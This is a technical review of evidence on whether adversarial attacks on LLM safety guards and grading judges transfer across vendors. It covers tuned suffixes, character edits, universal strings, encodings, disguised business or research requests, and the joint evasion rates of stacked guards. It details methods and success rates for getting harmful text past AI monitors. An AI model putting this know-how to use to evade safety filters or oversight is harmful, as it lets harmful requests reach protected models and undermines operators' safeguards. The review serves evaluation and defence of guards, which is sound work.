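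Prompt Guard missed 70% of the injections with altered characters and 3% of those with tuned wording, while ProtectAI v2 missed 20% and 68%, respectively. On these averages, running the two together looks useful because each is strong where the other is weak, but it would not stop the emoji technique, which gets past both every time.

Azure Prompt Shield is harder to attack this way because it returns no score for ranking words. Hackett and colleagues therefore ranked the words with ProtectAI v2, which returns scores, and used the rankings to decide which words to change in prompts aimed at Azure. They still sent the altered prompts to Azure and used its verdicts to guide the search.

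With the borrowed rankings, seven of the eight methods did better on injections, by 1 to 10 percentage points, and the eighth did slightly worse. The average success rate rose from about 64% to 70%. If Azure missed 41% of these injections unaltered, the share of the injections it would have caught that evaded it after alteration rose from roughly 39% to roughly 49%.

The effect on jailbreaks was too small to distinguish from noise. Hackett and colleagues report relative changes, so an increase from 9 successful jailbreaks to 12 appears as a gain of 33%. Across the eight methods, the change ranged from 2 fewer successes to 3 more, out of 78 jailbreaks. Azure missed 8 of the 78 when they were unaltered, and only 15 when they were altered by the best method with borrowed rankings.

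This is partial transfer, because the attacker reuses a guess about which words matter but still queries the target to complete the attack. It shows that practising on an open guard can help against a hosted one from another vendor, which partly supports the worry about surrogates. But the finished text didn't have to evade ProtectAI v2, so the experiment gives no joint evasion rate for the pair. It also covers only one pair in one direction, with ProtectAI v2 supplying the rankings and Azure as the target.

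Hackett and colleagues assumed they could query Azure without limit. They also acknowledge that altering a prompt may stop it from working on the protected model, and that they did not check this rigorously. For both reasons, the success rates may overstate how well an attacker would do against a service that monitors for repeated failures.

### Retraining Llama Guard against tuned attacks

The detectors in that study are mostly small encoders. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacked two larger guards, the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. It used twelve methods, ranging from GCG suffixes and word substitutions to rewriting whole sentences, and tested each method on 100 examples from each of three prompt collections. It then added a small trainable component to each guard to see whether the guard would resist the attacks.

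The component works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts the words it reads. Writing *x* for the embeddings, the guard instead processes

x + γ × Δ(x)

where Δ is a small network that learns a correction and γ is a single number that sets the correction's strength. Training starts with γ at or near zero, so at first the guard behaves almost exactly as before. As γ grows, the correction starts to cancel the disturbance that an attack introduces. Lv and colleagues also adjusted the guard's attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence which others, at intervals through the model. The original weights stay fixed. Training used only 600 examples, half of them attacked, and the additions amount to less than 0.1% of the guard's parameters and 2% more running time.

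The table averages accuracy over the twelve attacks.

| Guard | Prompts | Accuracy under attack, original guard | Accuracy under attack, with adapter | Accuracy on unaltered text, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 2% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 | AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 5% | 95% | 94% |
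| Llama Guard 2 | XSTest | 15% | 84% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2 | AdvBench | 1% | 78% | 94% |

Lv and colleagues summarise the original guards' accuracy under attack as 5% or less, but it is higher in two of the six rows. Still, neither guard withstood these attacks as Meta released it, and brief training on attacked examples helped a great deal. STShield, an earlier defence that Lv and colleagues adapted for comparison, reached about 70%.

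Most of the protection depended on adjusting attention as well as embeddings. On five of the tests using BeaverTails prompts, correcting only the embeddings brought Llama Guard 3's scores to 58–72%, and also adjusting attention at every fifth layer raised them to 94–98%. Rewritten sentences remained the hardest to catch. On AdvBench, Llama Guard 3 with the adapter scored 100% against GCG suffixes but only 66% and 73% against two rewriting methods.

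The drawback was that accuracy on unaltered text fell from 100% to between 92% and 94%. The starting figure was 100% because Lv and colleagues kept only examples whose labels Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and a human check all agreed on, which excluded anything Llama Guard 3 got wrong. The loss of 6 to 8 points could still be serious for an operator whose traffic is almost all harmless, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the new errors were false alarms.

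The adapter's success rate may also overstate its robustness. Its training examples came from the same three collections as the tests and covered the same broad kinds of attack. Lv and colleagues don't describe searching for new attacks against the guards after adding the adapter. If the attacked texts came from searches against the original guards, the high scores mean that those texts failed to transfer to a modified copy of the same guard. An attacker who searched against the modified version might do much better, as happened with the image defence PixelDefend.

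Lv and colleagues did not test whether any of these texts also evaded another vendor's guard. OpenAI's endpoint had already been used to help label the original examples, so they could have sent it the attacked versions and counted how many of its correct verdicts changed. That would have given a caught-only transfer rate from Meta's guards to OpenAI's for each of twelve attacks.

The failure of both versions of Llama Guard doesn't establish the rate either. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish between two safeguards that fail on the same wording of a harmful request and two that each fail on a different wording of it. A stack receives one wording at a time, so an attack gets through only if the guards all fail on the same wording. High success against each guard separately doesn't show whether they do.

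### Suffixes tuned on a small classifier

For text, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes closest to answering this question. Leong used GCG to tune suffixes against a safety classifier built on DeBERTa, a small encoder model. The search produced 49 harmful inputs that the classifier scored as safe. Leong then tested the same inputs on other guards that were not used in the search.

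Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of the 49 successful attacks. The other 12 evaded both guards, a transfer rate of 24%. Text-Moderation, a KoalaAI classifier that Leong had fine-tuned further, flagged 46 and missed 3, a transfer rate of 6%. With only 49 inputs, the plausible range is about 15% to 38% for Llama Guard 3 and 2% to 17% for Text-Moderation. Llama Guard 3 might have missed some of the 12 requests even without a suffix.

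Fewer attacks carried over to Text-Moderation than to Llama Guard 3, even though Text-Moderation is more closely related to the source classifier. Like the source, it uses DeBERTa, and Leong fine-tuned it on the same dataset, WildGuardMix. Both guards received the same 49 inputs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A difference in how many harmful requests each guard catches to begin with could explain it. So could Text-Moderation's training, which may have fitted it particularly well to the dataset's definition of harm. An operator therefore can't assume that the guard with the less similar design will be the better backup.

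General-purpose models did about as well when used as the second guard. GPT-4o-mini flagged 84% of 49 adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones.

These rates apply to an attacker who ignores the second guard. In a separate experiment, Leong tuned suffixes against two classifiers at once, with white-box access to both, and got both to score 11 of 20 prompts as safe. The two classifiers were closely related, so the same approach would probably work less well on guards from different vendors. Still, a 24% transfer rate shouldn't reassure an operator whose guards can both be downloaded, because an attacker can tune against both.

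Leong's preprint has had nineteen corrections since its previous public version, including revised transfer counts, but the main findings about second guards did not change direction. The result also fits reasonably well with the 31 to 42% that Furniturewala and Zubiaga found when they tuned toxic statements on similar small classifiers and tried them on Llama Guard 2. Both studies used a small encoder as the source and a version of Llama Guard as the target. Results might be quite different in the other direction, or between two guards of Llama Guard's size.

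### The missing matrix

No published matrix appears to show how often text tuned on Llama Guard evades ShieldGemma or WildGuard, or the reverse. Several studies include some of these guards but don't answer the question. Leong tested how ShieldGemma responds to changes in incoming traffic, and used WildGuard's training data but not WildGuard itself. Young ran ShieldGemma, WildGuard and eight other guards on the same 1,445 prompts, but didn't tune any prompts on one guard and test them on the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a full matrix, but it includes only one guard model.

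Evidence from the models behind AI agents suggests that transfer between guards could depend heavily on their base models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes tuned on Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model succeeded about 22 to 36% of the time on other Qwen models. Suffixes tuned for a single task succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models were following instructions rather than classifying text, so the figures don't apply directly to guards. But if guards behave similarly, attacks might transfer much more successfully between two guards built on Qwen, even by different vendors, than between Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

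The missing experiment isn't especially difficult. A researcher would collect harmful texts that all three guards catch, tune attacks against each guard in turn, and test the successful ones on the other two, filling six off-diagonal cells. The main obstacle is ShieldGemma's low detection rate. In Young's tests, the nine-billion-parameter version caught 32% of harmful prompts, compared with 78% for WildGuard. Ruling out a transfer rate above 1% requires at least about 300 successful attacks per source guard. Finding 300 texts that every guard catches would take at least 930 similar texts, and the researcher would need more because some attack searches will fail.

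## Can one fixed string defeat guards from several vendors?

A universal attack is a fixed string that works on many inputs without a new search for each one. If the same string also worked on guards from different vendors, using those guards together would add little protection. Researchers have found strings that work on many inputs to one guard, but the evidence that one string works across vendors is weaker. It comes mostly from general chat models asked to act as guards and from models that grade mathematics answers, and success varies greatly between targets.

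### Two meanings of "universal"

A guard G returns G(x) = 1 if it flags text x and G(x) = 0 if it passes x. A string s is universal over inputs for G if G(s + x) = 0 for most of the harmful texts x that G flags without s. It is universal over guards if this holds for most of the guards that operators use.

A string that works on many inputs may not work on many guards, and vice versa. Suppose the film website trained its guard on thousands of studio press releases, all labelled free of spoilers and all ending with the same legal notice. The guard may learn to pass anything that carries the notice. A user who pastes the notice under each post could then get spoilers for any film past that guard, but the notice would have no effect on a guard trained on other data. Conversely, an odd turn of phrase might get one spoiler past every guard but be useless for the next film.

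The first evidence that one fixed change can work across both many inputs and several models came from image classifiers. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) computed one fixed change to images for each of six network designs and tested it on the other five. The change computed for VGG-19 altered the classification of more than 53% of images on every other network tested. The paper calls such changes "doubly-universal", though only some of the six transferred this well. All the networks were also trained on the same photographs, which makes transfer easier.

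For chat models, whether one suffix works across many requests can depend on the target model. *AnchorRep* (2026) took 15 suffixes that GCG had tuned for particular harmful requests and reused them on other requests. Without added defences, they worked 51.3% of the time overall, but less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. The most reusable suffix worked on 93.1% of attempts, even though GCG had fitted it only loosely to the request it was tuned for.

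### Strings found on Vicuna and Guanaco

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) made an early and strong claim in *PRP* that such strings work on guards from different vendors. The guards they attacked check the protected model's replies, which the attacker doesn't write, so the attack has two parts. The first is a string that makes the guard pass any harmful reply that follows it. The second is wording in the user's prompt that leads the protected model to begin its reply with that string.

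In the hardest test, the attacker had no access to the guard. The researchers searched for strings on four surrogates, two sizes each of the open chat models Vicuna and Guanaco, and then attacked systems guarded by Meta's Llama 2 70B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's Gemini Pro. They used 100 harmful requests and three protected models that rarely refuse, to simulate an attacker who had already jailbroken them. The table shows how often a reply got through, first without the attack and then with it.

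| Protected model | No guard, no attack | Llama 2 70B as guard | GPT-3.5 as guard | Gemini Pro as guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 8%, then 66% | 13%, then 80% | 4%, then 59% |
| WizardLM-7B-Uncensored | 57% | 9%, then 61% | 8%, then 80% | 9%, then 66% |
| WizardLM-Falcon-7B-Uncensored | 79% | 17%, then 53% | 19%, then 85% | 13%, then 67% |

Results were similar for better-aligned protected models when the researchers also rewrote the requests to be persuasive. Between 74% and 88% of those attempts succeeded.

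These effects are large, but they measure the whole system rather than the guard alone. In the second row, 57% of requests got an answer with no guard, and 80% did with GPT-3.5 as the guard and the attack in use. A guard can only block replies, so the attack must have made the protected model more likely to answer. Mangaokar and colleagues accept this, and attribute it to the part of the prompt that gets the string repeated. The Mistral-7B row better isolates the effect on the guard, because that model already answered 99% of requests and the attack could barely raise that rate.

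The definition of success is a bigger problem. A reply counted as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". If the protected model's reply was off topic or too garbled to use, the guard would be right to pass it, but the attack would still count as a success. Without the attack, the guards stopped most of Mistral-7B's replies, so those replies were presumably harmful, but replies that open with a string of gibberish may not be. Random strings of the same length would have been a useful control, but Mangaokar and colleagues report none for these guards.

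The three guards in the table were general chat models, not purpose-built guard models. Each was given a reply and asked in one sentence whether the reply was harmful. The GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro versions were those available in February 2024, and their vendors have since replaced them.

Mangaokar and colleagues attacked the original Llama Guard, but only with access to it. Between 82% and 93% of attempts succeeded, compared with 27% to 48% without the attack. Query access worked as well as white-box access. With Mistral-7B as the protected model, the attack succeeded 93% of the time when the search used only the guard's output probabilities and 91% when it also used the weights. Llama Guard therefore has strings that are close to universal across inputs, and an attacker doesn't need its weights to find them. The experiment gives no success rate for strings found on another model and then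 used on Llama Guard.

It gives no joint evasion rate for a stack of guards either. For Mistral-7B, the success rates against the three guards were 66%, 80% and 59%. Mangaokar and colleagues don't report whether a single string produced all three rates. If one did, it would have beaten all three guards on between 5 and 59 of the 100 requests, depending on how much the guards' failures overlapped.

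An attacker might defeat several guards without a universal string by putting a separate string for each guard in the same message. PRP doesn't test whether each string would still work alongside the others. Output guards should make this harder, because the protected model has to copy the strings into its response, and PRP found that it copied longer strings less reliably.

### Poor transfer among thirteen chat models

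PRP built on the 2023 finding that GCG suffixes tuned on Vicuna also work on commercial chat models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested that finding on 13 open models. They tuned three suffixes on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco models used in the original study. They used Llama Guard, instead of a search for refusal phrases, to decide whether an answer was harmful, and reported how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers.

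Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those tuned only on Vicuna also worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. On six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average increase was close to zero. Developers had trained those six on comparisons between better and worse answers, while they had trained the more vulnerable models only to imitate good ones. Suffixes tuned on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model didn't work on the other, so transfer could fail even within one vendor's family. Two other attack methods transferred just as inconsistently.

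Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 study, using that study's measure of success. They tuned suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on 388 new ones. Success rates on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT were similar to the original results, but the suffixes had no effect on Llama-2-7b-chat. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, and found little transfer to GPT-4. The original numbers were sound, but the choice of targets made transfer seem more general than it was.

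Suffixes that worked on many different requests did not work on every model. In a test on 388 requests they had not been tuned on, the same suffixes worked on hundreds when the target was a susceptible model, but on none when it was Llama 2. In a further test on models trained only by imitation, suffixes tuned on one set of harmful requests also worked on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics.

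This doesn't refute PRP, because jailbreaking a chat model and fooling a guard are different tasks, and PRP's own data suggest that fooling a guard is easier. Suffixes tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco never got a harmful answer out of Llama 2 70B as an unguarded chat model. When the same model served as the guard, strings tuned on nearly the same surrogates got 53% to 66% of attempts through. The refusal-phrase measure may account for some of that gap, but it would have to account for nearly all of it for the two results to agree. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a chat model that is hard to jailbreak will be hard to fool when prompted to act as a guard.

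Fewer studies test purpose-built guards from several vendors. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an emoji-based attack that lowered detection of unsafe content by an average of 12% across ten models, including Llama Guard and WildGuard. That modest average includes a near-total failure by ShieldLM, whose detection rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5% under one jailbreak.

### Short strings that fool graders

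More detailed evidence on fixed strings comes from LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. A typical judge sees a question, a proposed answer and the correct answer, and outputs "yes" if the two answers match. It checks for correctness rather than safety, but its verdict depends on whether "yes" scores higher than "no", as it does for Shieldstral and the guards in PRP.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tried the same ten short strings on judges from several vendors, submitting each in place of an answer. Some were a single punctuation mark, which GPT-4o accepted as correct up to 35% of the time. One two-word opening phrase with no answer after it fooled models from two vendors, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, at rates as high as 60% to 90%.

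In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) replaced the hand-picked list with an automated search for short strings that a language model would be likely to write. They ran it separately on six general-purpose judges, three from the Qwen family, two from Llama and one from Gemma, using four sets of questions. The revised paper reports that in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have rejected (a caught-only rate).

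The 90% figure counts a question if any string in a large pool fooled the judge on it, so it doesn't measure how well a single string works. On one question set, the best single string fooled Llama-3.3-70B on 32.7% of questions, the 70 best together on 71%, and all 936 together on 99.85%. Across all the judges, the median string worked on 30.3% of questions. The figure also doesn't measure transfer between judges, because each judge faced strings found on that same judge.

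The ten hand-picked strings are a fairer test of universality across judges because every judge faced the same ten. On average, at least one of them fooled the six general-purpose judges on 54% to 72% of questions in three of the sets and 97% in the fourth. But against four models trained specifically as judges, the ten strings never succeeded on more than 0.7% of questions. Only one of those four had been trained to resist them.

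These experiments also replace the whole answer with the string, which has no equivalent for a guard, because a user who replaces a harmful request with a punctuation mark leaves nothing harmful to pass. The closer comparison is a string added to the end of a wrong answer. In that setting, Li and colleagues' pools fooled Omni-Judge, a specialised judge built on Llama 3, on 58.1% of questions, and Llama-3.2-3B on 27.5%. The rates for the Qwen and Gemma judges ranged from 3.5% to 23%, except for two specialised judges built on Qwen2.5, which were never fooled. Even these rates count a question as a success if any one of several hundred strings worked.

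### Which strings cross between families?

Li and colleagues then compared strings found on general-purpose models from a judge's own family with strings found on other families. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string fooled the judge when the string replaced the answer. The last two columns give this share for other families' strings after adversarial training (further training on strings known to work).

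| Judge | Own family's strings | Other families' strings | After training on a plain sample | After training on a balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (Llama 3 8B) | 99.1% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4% | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR (Qwen2.5 7B) | 4.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Omni-Judge was much more vulnerable to strings from its own model family. Strings found on other Llama models worked on nearly every question, while a larger pool from Qwen and Gemma models worked on less than a third. Strings from any family worked on Qwen3-30B, but Qwen2.5-RLVR resisted both pools, even though it is also a Qwen model.

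The kinds of string that worked also differed between judges. Most strings that transferred to Omni-Judge contained formatting markers or words associated with grading, such as "answer". When Li and colleagues removed every such string from the pool, the success rate of other families' strings on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. On Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also worked on that judge. One bland remark of agreement, submitted as the whole answer, was marked correct on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the set. Stripping markers from Qwen3-30B's input made no difference. A preprocessing step that protects one vendor's model may therefore not protect another's.

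A filter for gibberish wouldn't help much either. Such filters measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low probability. The strings from Li and colleagues' own search had perplexities between 1 and 100, while the GCG strings they generated for comparison had perplexities between a million and a hundred million.

Direct attacks on Omni-Judge were weaker than transferred ones. When Li and colleagues ran their search on it directly, they got 526 candidate strings, but 491 contained a correct answer to one of the test questions, which a judge is supposed to accept. Each of the other 35 worked on only one question. The search proposes text that the target model is likely to generate, and Omni-Judge tends to generate plausible answers rather than the formatting fragments that fool it. The diagonal cell of a transfer matrix is usually the highest in its column, but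 here it would have been close to the lowest. A vendor that tested its model only by running this search on it would have missed a serious weakness.

A judge that withstands one pool of strings may still be fooled by another kind. Strings found on other models fooled a fourth specialised judge, general-verifier, on less than 4% of questions in every set. Ten strings that imitated the layout of the form the judge reads fooled it on 32% of questions in one set and 1% in another. Those ten are closer to injected instructions than to the short fragments in the main pool.

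### Training against known strings

The table's last two columns show that adversarial training can work across vendors, depending on the training data. Li and colleagues trained each judge on 10,000 examples, half of which it should reject, using strings found on models from its own family. They then tested it on strings from other families. For the two Qwen judges, a plain sample of strings was enough to bring the success rate below 1%. For Omni-Judge, the same procedure cut the success rate of its own family's strings to zero but slightly raised the success rate of other families' strings.

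Training on a wider variety of strings made the judge harder to fool. Most strings in the Llama pool belonged to two of nine types, and nearly all the remaining failures on the worst question set involved a type that came from Qwen models. Giving each of the nine types equal weight reduced the attack success rate on Omni-Judge to 10.0%. After training on the ten strings that fooled the judge on the most questions, strings from other families still worked 98% of the time, compared with 4% after training on ten chosen for variety. In both cases the judge still accepted every correct answer.

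The hardened judges did less well against strings from a new search. Li and colleagues repeated the search on two general-purpose models with a different random starting point and found 3,954 new strings. At least one of these fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B on about 10% of questions, up from 0.4%, and the balanced version of Omni-Judge on about 12%. Of the strings the second search found on the Llama model, 63% were new, so a blocklist of known strings would have stopped only a minority of them.

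All of this concerns grading, and Li and colleagues exclude safety filters from their scope. If guards respond to training in the same way, a vendor that hardens its guard only with strings found on its own models could report near-perfect resistance and still be vulnerable to strings found on a competitor's. The vendor would need to train on strings from several vendors' models and hold some back for testing.

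## Do jailbreak templates and rewrites evade many guards at once?

Disguised requests often evade several guards at once, although guards differ widely in how many they miss. In the most extreme result, nine guards judged 28 requests that Young had written to look like routine business enquiries. For at least 20 of them, no guard gave a correct verdict.

Nobody tunes a jailbreak template against a particular guard, so there is no source guard and no transfer rate to calculate. If three guards all pass a harmful request rewritten as a bedtime story, they have a shared weakness, which is different from transfer. Their vendors may have trained them on similar data.

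A harmful request that gets past both of the bank's guards reaches the protected model, whether the attacker tuned it on Llama Guard for a week or copied the wording from a forum. Both cases count equally towards the joint evasion rate.

Whether an attacker copies a template or searches for a perturbation affects which defences are useful. Copying a template requires no access to any guard, so keeping a guard's weights secret doesn't help. Banning accounts after repeated failures doesn't help either if the template works the first time. But vendors can easily collect a popular template and add it to their training data, whereas a search can produce a new perturbation every time.

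In practice the two can overlap. Someone who tries twenty templates on one guard and keeps the three that work has done a crude search. If those three also evade a second guard, part of that success is transfer.

### Framing a request and rewriting it

Some templates surround a harmful request without changing it, so the guard can still detect the request. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack, for example, searched for combinations of 30 stock framing sentences to put before the original request. With a guard model in place, 3% of attempts got a harmful answer, compared with 74% with no safeguard. In a second attack, a language model rewrote the prompts, and 19% got through using about a thirtieth of the search budget.

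Both attacks took the guard into account, so neither used pure templates. The study also included only one guard model. Still, the comparison suggests that rewording a request is more dangerous than putting it inside a story.

Encoding a request hides some or all of its wording. *BitBypass* (Nakka and Saxena, 2025) reports that one encoding raised the share of harmful requests passing five guards from 0–18% to 22–93%. The guards were OpenAI's moderation service, three versions of Llama Guard, and ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 2 and 3 resisted it best. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 18 guards, also found them vulnerable to encoded prompts.

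An encoded request helps the attacker only if the protected model can decode it, so this weakness matters most when a small guard screens a much more capable model. As with the character-level changes Hackett and colleagues tested, one fix can help every guard in the stack. An operator whose customers have no reason to send encoded text can reject it before it reaches any guard.

### Public prompts and new ones

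Young's 2025 evaluation compared how well guards from several vendors handle public prompts and new ones. Its ten guards came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, along with a community version of the original Llama Guard. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections. These included plain harmful requests from the research benchmark JailbreakBench, jailbreaks shared by internet users, and ordinary harmless conversations. One collection of shared jailbreaks dates from 2022 and 2023, before nearly all of these guards came out, so the people who wrote them could hardly have tuned them against those guards.

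Young wrote the other 145 prompts for the study and labelled 135 of them as harmful. Most avoid openly harmful wording and give a plausible reason for asking, such as academic research or a company security review.

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Every other guard in the comparison also lost accuracy. Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set.

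The table's last two columns remove this effect by estimating the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. The estimates combine Young's accuracy figures with each guard's overall results on harmful and harmless prompts. They are ranges because a guard could have correctly classified anywhere from none to all of the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Vendor | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Errors on harmless prompts | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
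|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | IBM | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google | 66.2% | 27.6% | 6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | NVIDIA | 64.8% | 24.1% | 10% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Meta | 60.9% | 51.0% | 36% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
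| ShieldGemma 9B | Google | 57.5% | 29.7% | 4% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | IBM | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | 51.1% | 24.8% | 3% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Young concludes that all the guards do substantially worse on new attacks. On harmful prompts alone, this is clearly true of the first five in the table, but the other four show little or no drop, given a margin of error of about 8 points on the new set. Llama Guard 3 8B seems to lose 26 points of accuracy, but it caught only about a fifth of harmful prompts in either set.

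On the new prompts, Qwen3Guard falls from first to fifth in accuracy, while Llama Guard 3 1B rises from sixth to first and Granite Guardian 3.2 from eighth to second. Both guards that rose also wrongly flagged more than a third of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 1B caught about half of the harmful new prompts but wrongly flagged 36% of harmless ones, so it was only modestly better than a guard that flags prompts at random. Granite Guardian 3.3, third on both sets, caught almost as many of the harmful new prompts and made a third as many errors on harmless ones. An operator expecting unfamiliar attacks would probably do better with it than with either of the two guards ranked above it.

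Young suggests that the guards may have seen the public prompts during training. That is possible, but the new prompts are also subtler, and the study can't separate the two explanations. A researcher could test this by writing fresh prompts in the blunt style of the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those, memorisation would not be the main reason for its lower detection rate on the new prompts.

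Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the new prompts asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks for an exception to a shop's returns policy. Many vendors' policies allow such requests, so a guard that passes them hasn't been evaded. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't show that their labels match each vendor's policy. The public set has a similar problem, since some shared jailbreaks tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona without asking for anything harmful. A guard such as Llama Guard, which checks for harmful subject matter, may have nothing to flag in them.

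A guard's accuracy can also depend on the instructions that accompany each prompt. Young tried seven versions of these instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A guard that does poorly in someone else's test may therefore do better with different instructions.

Even with these reservations, disguising harmful requests seems to work against many guards. On average, the guards missed between 8% and 24% of JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests, depending on the subject. They missed about 45% of the shared jailbreaks, even though these used well-known templates that users had first posted years earlier. They missed 74% of new requests framed as research and 87% of those framed as business enquiries.

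### Five guards on the same attacked items

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested guards from several vendors on unsafe text about fields such as finance, law and hiring. The attacked version of the benchmark adds text meant to distract the guard, mislead it about its categories or command it to give a particular verdict. GPT-4o refined the added text using feedback from a guard, so these attacks are not pure templates. If that guard was one of the five below, its rate measures a direct attack and the other four rates measure transfer.

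The comparison covers only items that all five guards flagged before the attack, so the rates are caught-only rates with a shared denominator. Few other comparisons of guards provide such rates.

| Guard | Developer | Average evasion rate | Lowest and highest by field |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 19.8% | 4% and 36% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | not a single vendor's guard model | 64.5% | 33% and 99% |
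| Aegis Defensive | NVIDIA | 67.7% | 42% and 89% |
| MDJudge 2 | OpenSafetyLab | 77.6% | 53% and 97% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | IBM | 92.8% | 67% and over 99% |

WildGuard was far more resistant than the others, so one guard in a stack can catch many attacks that the rest miss. But adding a second guard to WildGuard might do little. Granite Guardian stopped only 7.2% of the attacked items, so if both guards received the same attacked text, adding it could have reduced WildGuard's miss rate from 19.8% to 12.6% at best.

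The guards also tended to fail on similar subjects. For items based on the EU's AI Act, Kang and colleagues found that the guards were harder to fool about practices the Act bans outright, such as manipulating vulnerable people, than about less strictly regulated risks. This suggests some overlap in their failures, but two guards can struggle with the same subject and still miss different items within it.

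### Do the guards miss the same prompts?

Average scores alone can't show whether a template or rewrite evades many guards at once. Suppose the film website tests two spoiler guards with four templates (a bedtime story, a quiz question, a letter and a weather forecast), each applied to 25 film endings. Each guard misses 50 of the 100 prompts.

| | Guard A misses | Guard B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
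| Full overlap | all stories and quizzes | all stories and quizzes | 50 of 100 |
| No overlap | all stories and quizzes | all letters and forecasts | 0 of 100 |
| Independent misses | half of each template | half of each template | about 25 of 100 |

If both guards miss exactly the same templates, a user who notices that bedtime stories work can get every later spoiler past both, so the 50% joint evasion rate understates the risk. If the guards have no misses in common, none of the four templates gets past both. If their misses are independent, no template works reliably, but a user who tries all four on each ending will get about 68% of endings through.

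Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. If the guards' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same inputs, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, ρ is 1 for full overlap, −1 for no overlap and 0 for independent misses. People who advise stacking safeguards usually assume that ρ is close to 0, but Alotaibi and Ahmed say that no earlier work had measured it for any pair. No published study appears to report it for two vendors' guards tested on jailbreak templates. Qwen3Guard missed 18% of Young's harmful prompts and WildGuard missed 22%, so a stack of the two would miss 4% if ρ were 0 and 12% if it were 0.5.

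The published averages limit how many harmful prompts Qwen3Guard and WildGuard could both have missed. On the public prompts, both missed at most about 10%, because Qwen3Guard alone missed no more than that. On the new prompts, Qwen3Guard caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones and WildGuard at most 60. Even if they never caught the same prompt, at least 26 (19%) got past both. The share of harmful prompts that got past both guards was therefore higher on the new prompts than on the public ones.

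The business enquiries show the same thing more clearly. Young's percentages for these 28 prompts are consistent with nine guards having been tested, which gives 252 verdicts, 8 of them correct. Llama Guard 3 1B caught a quarter of the enquiries, giving 7 of the correct verdicts, and the other eight guards gave one between them. At least 20 enquiries were therefore misjudged by every guard. About 24 of the errors weren't "safe" labels, probably because a guard answered the enquiry or gave no readable verdict. An operator who blocks messages in such cases would stop some of these enquiries. A few of the enquiries are arguably harmless, including one about how a company detects tampering with its equipment.

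Young also found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards misclassified, mostly role-play jailbreaks and research-framed requests. If the guards had missed harmful prompts independently, at the rates Young measured, one would expect only about 140. Some of the 291 could be harmless prompts that most guards flagged, but the guards flagged too few harmless prompts to explain the difference. The guards' misses therefore overlap more than chance would predict, at least partly because some kinds of prompt are hard for most of them.

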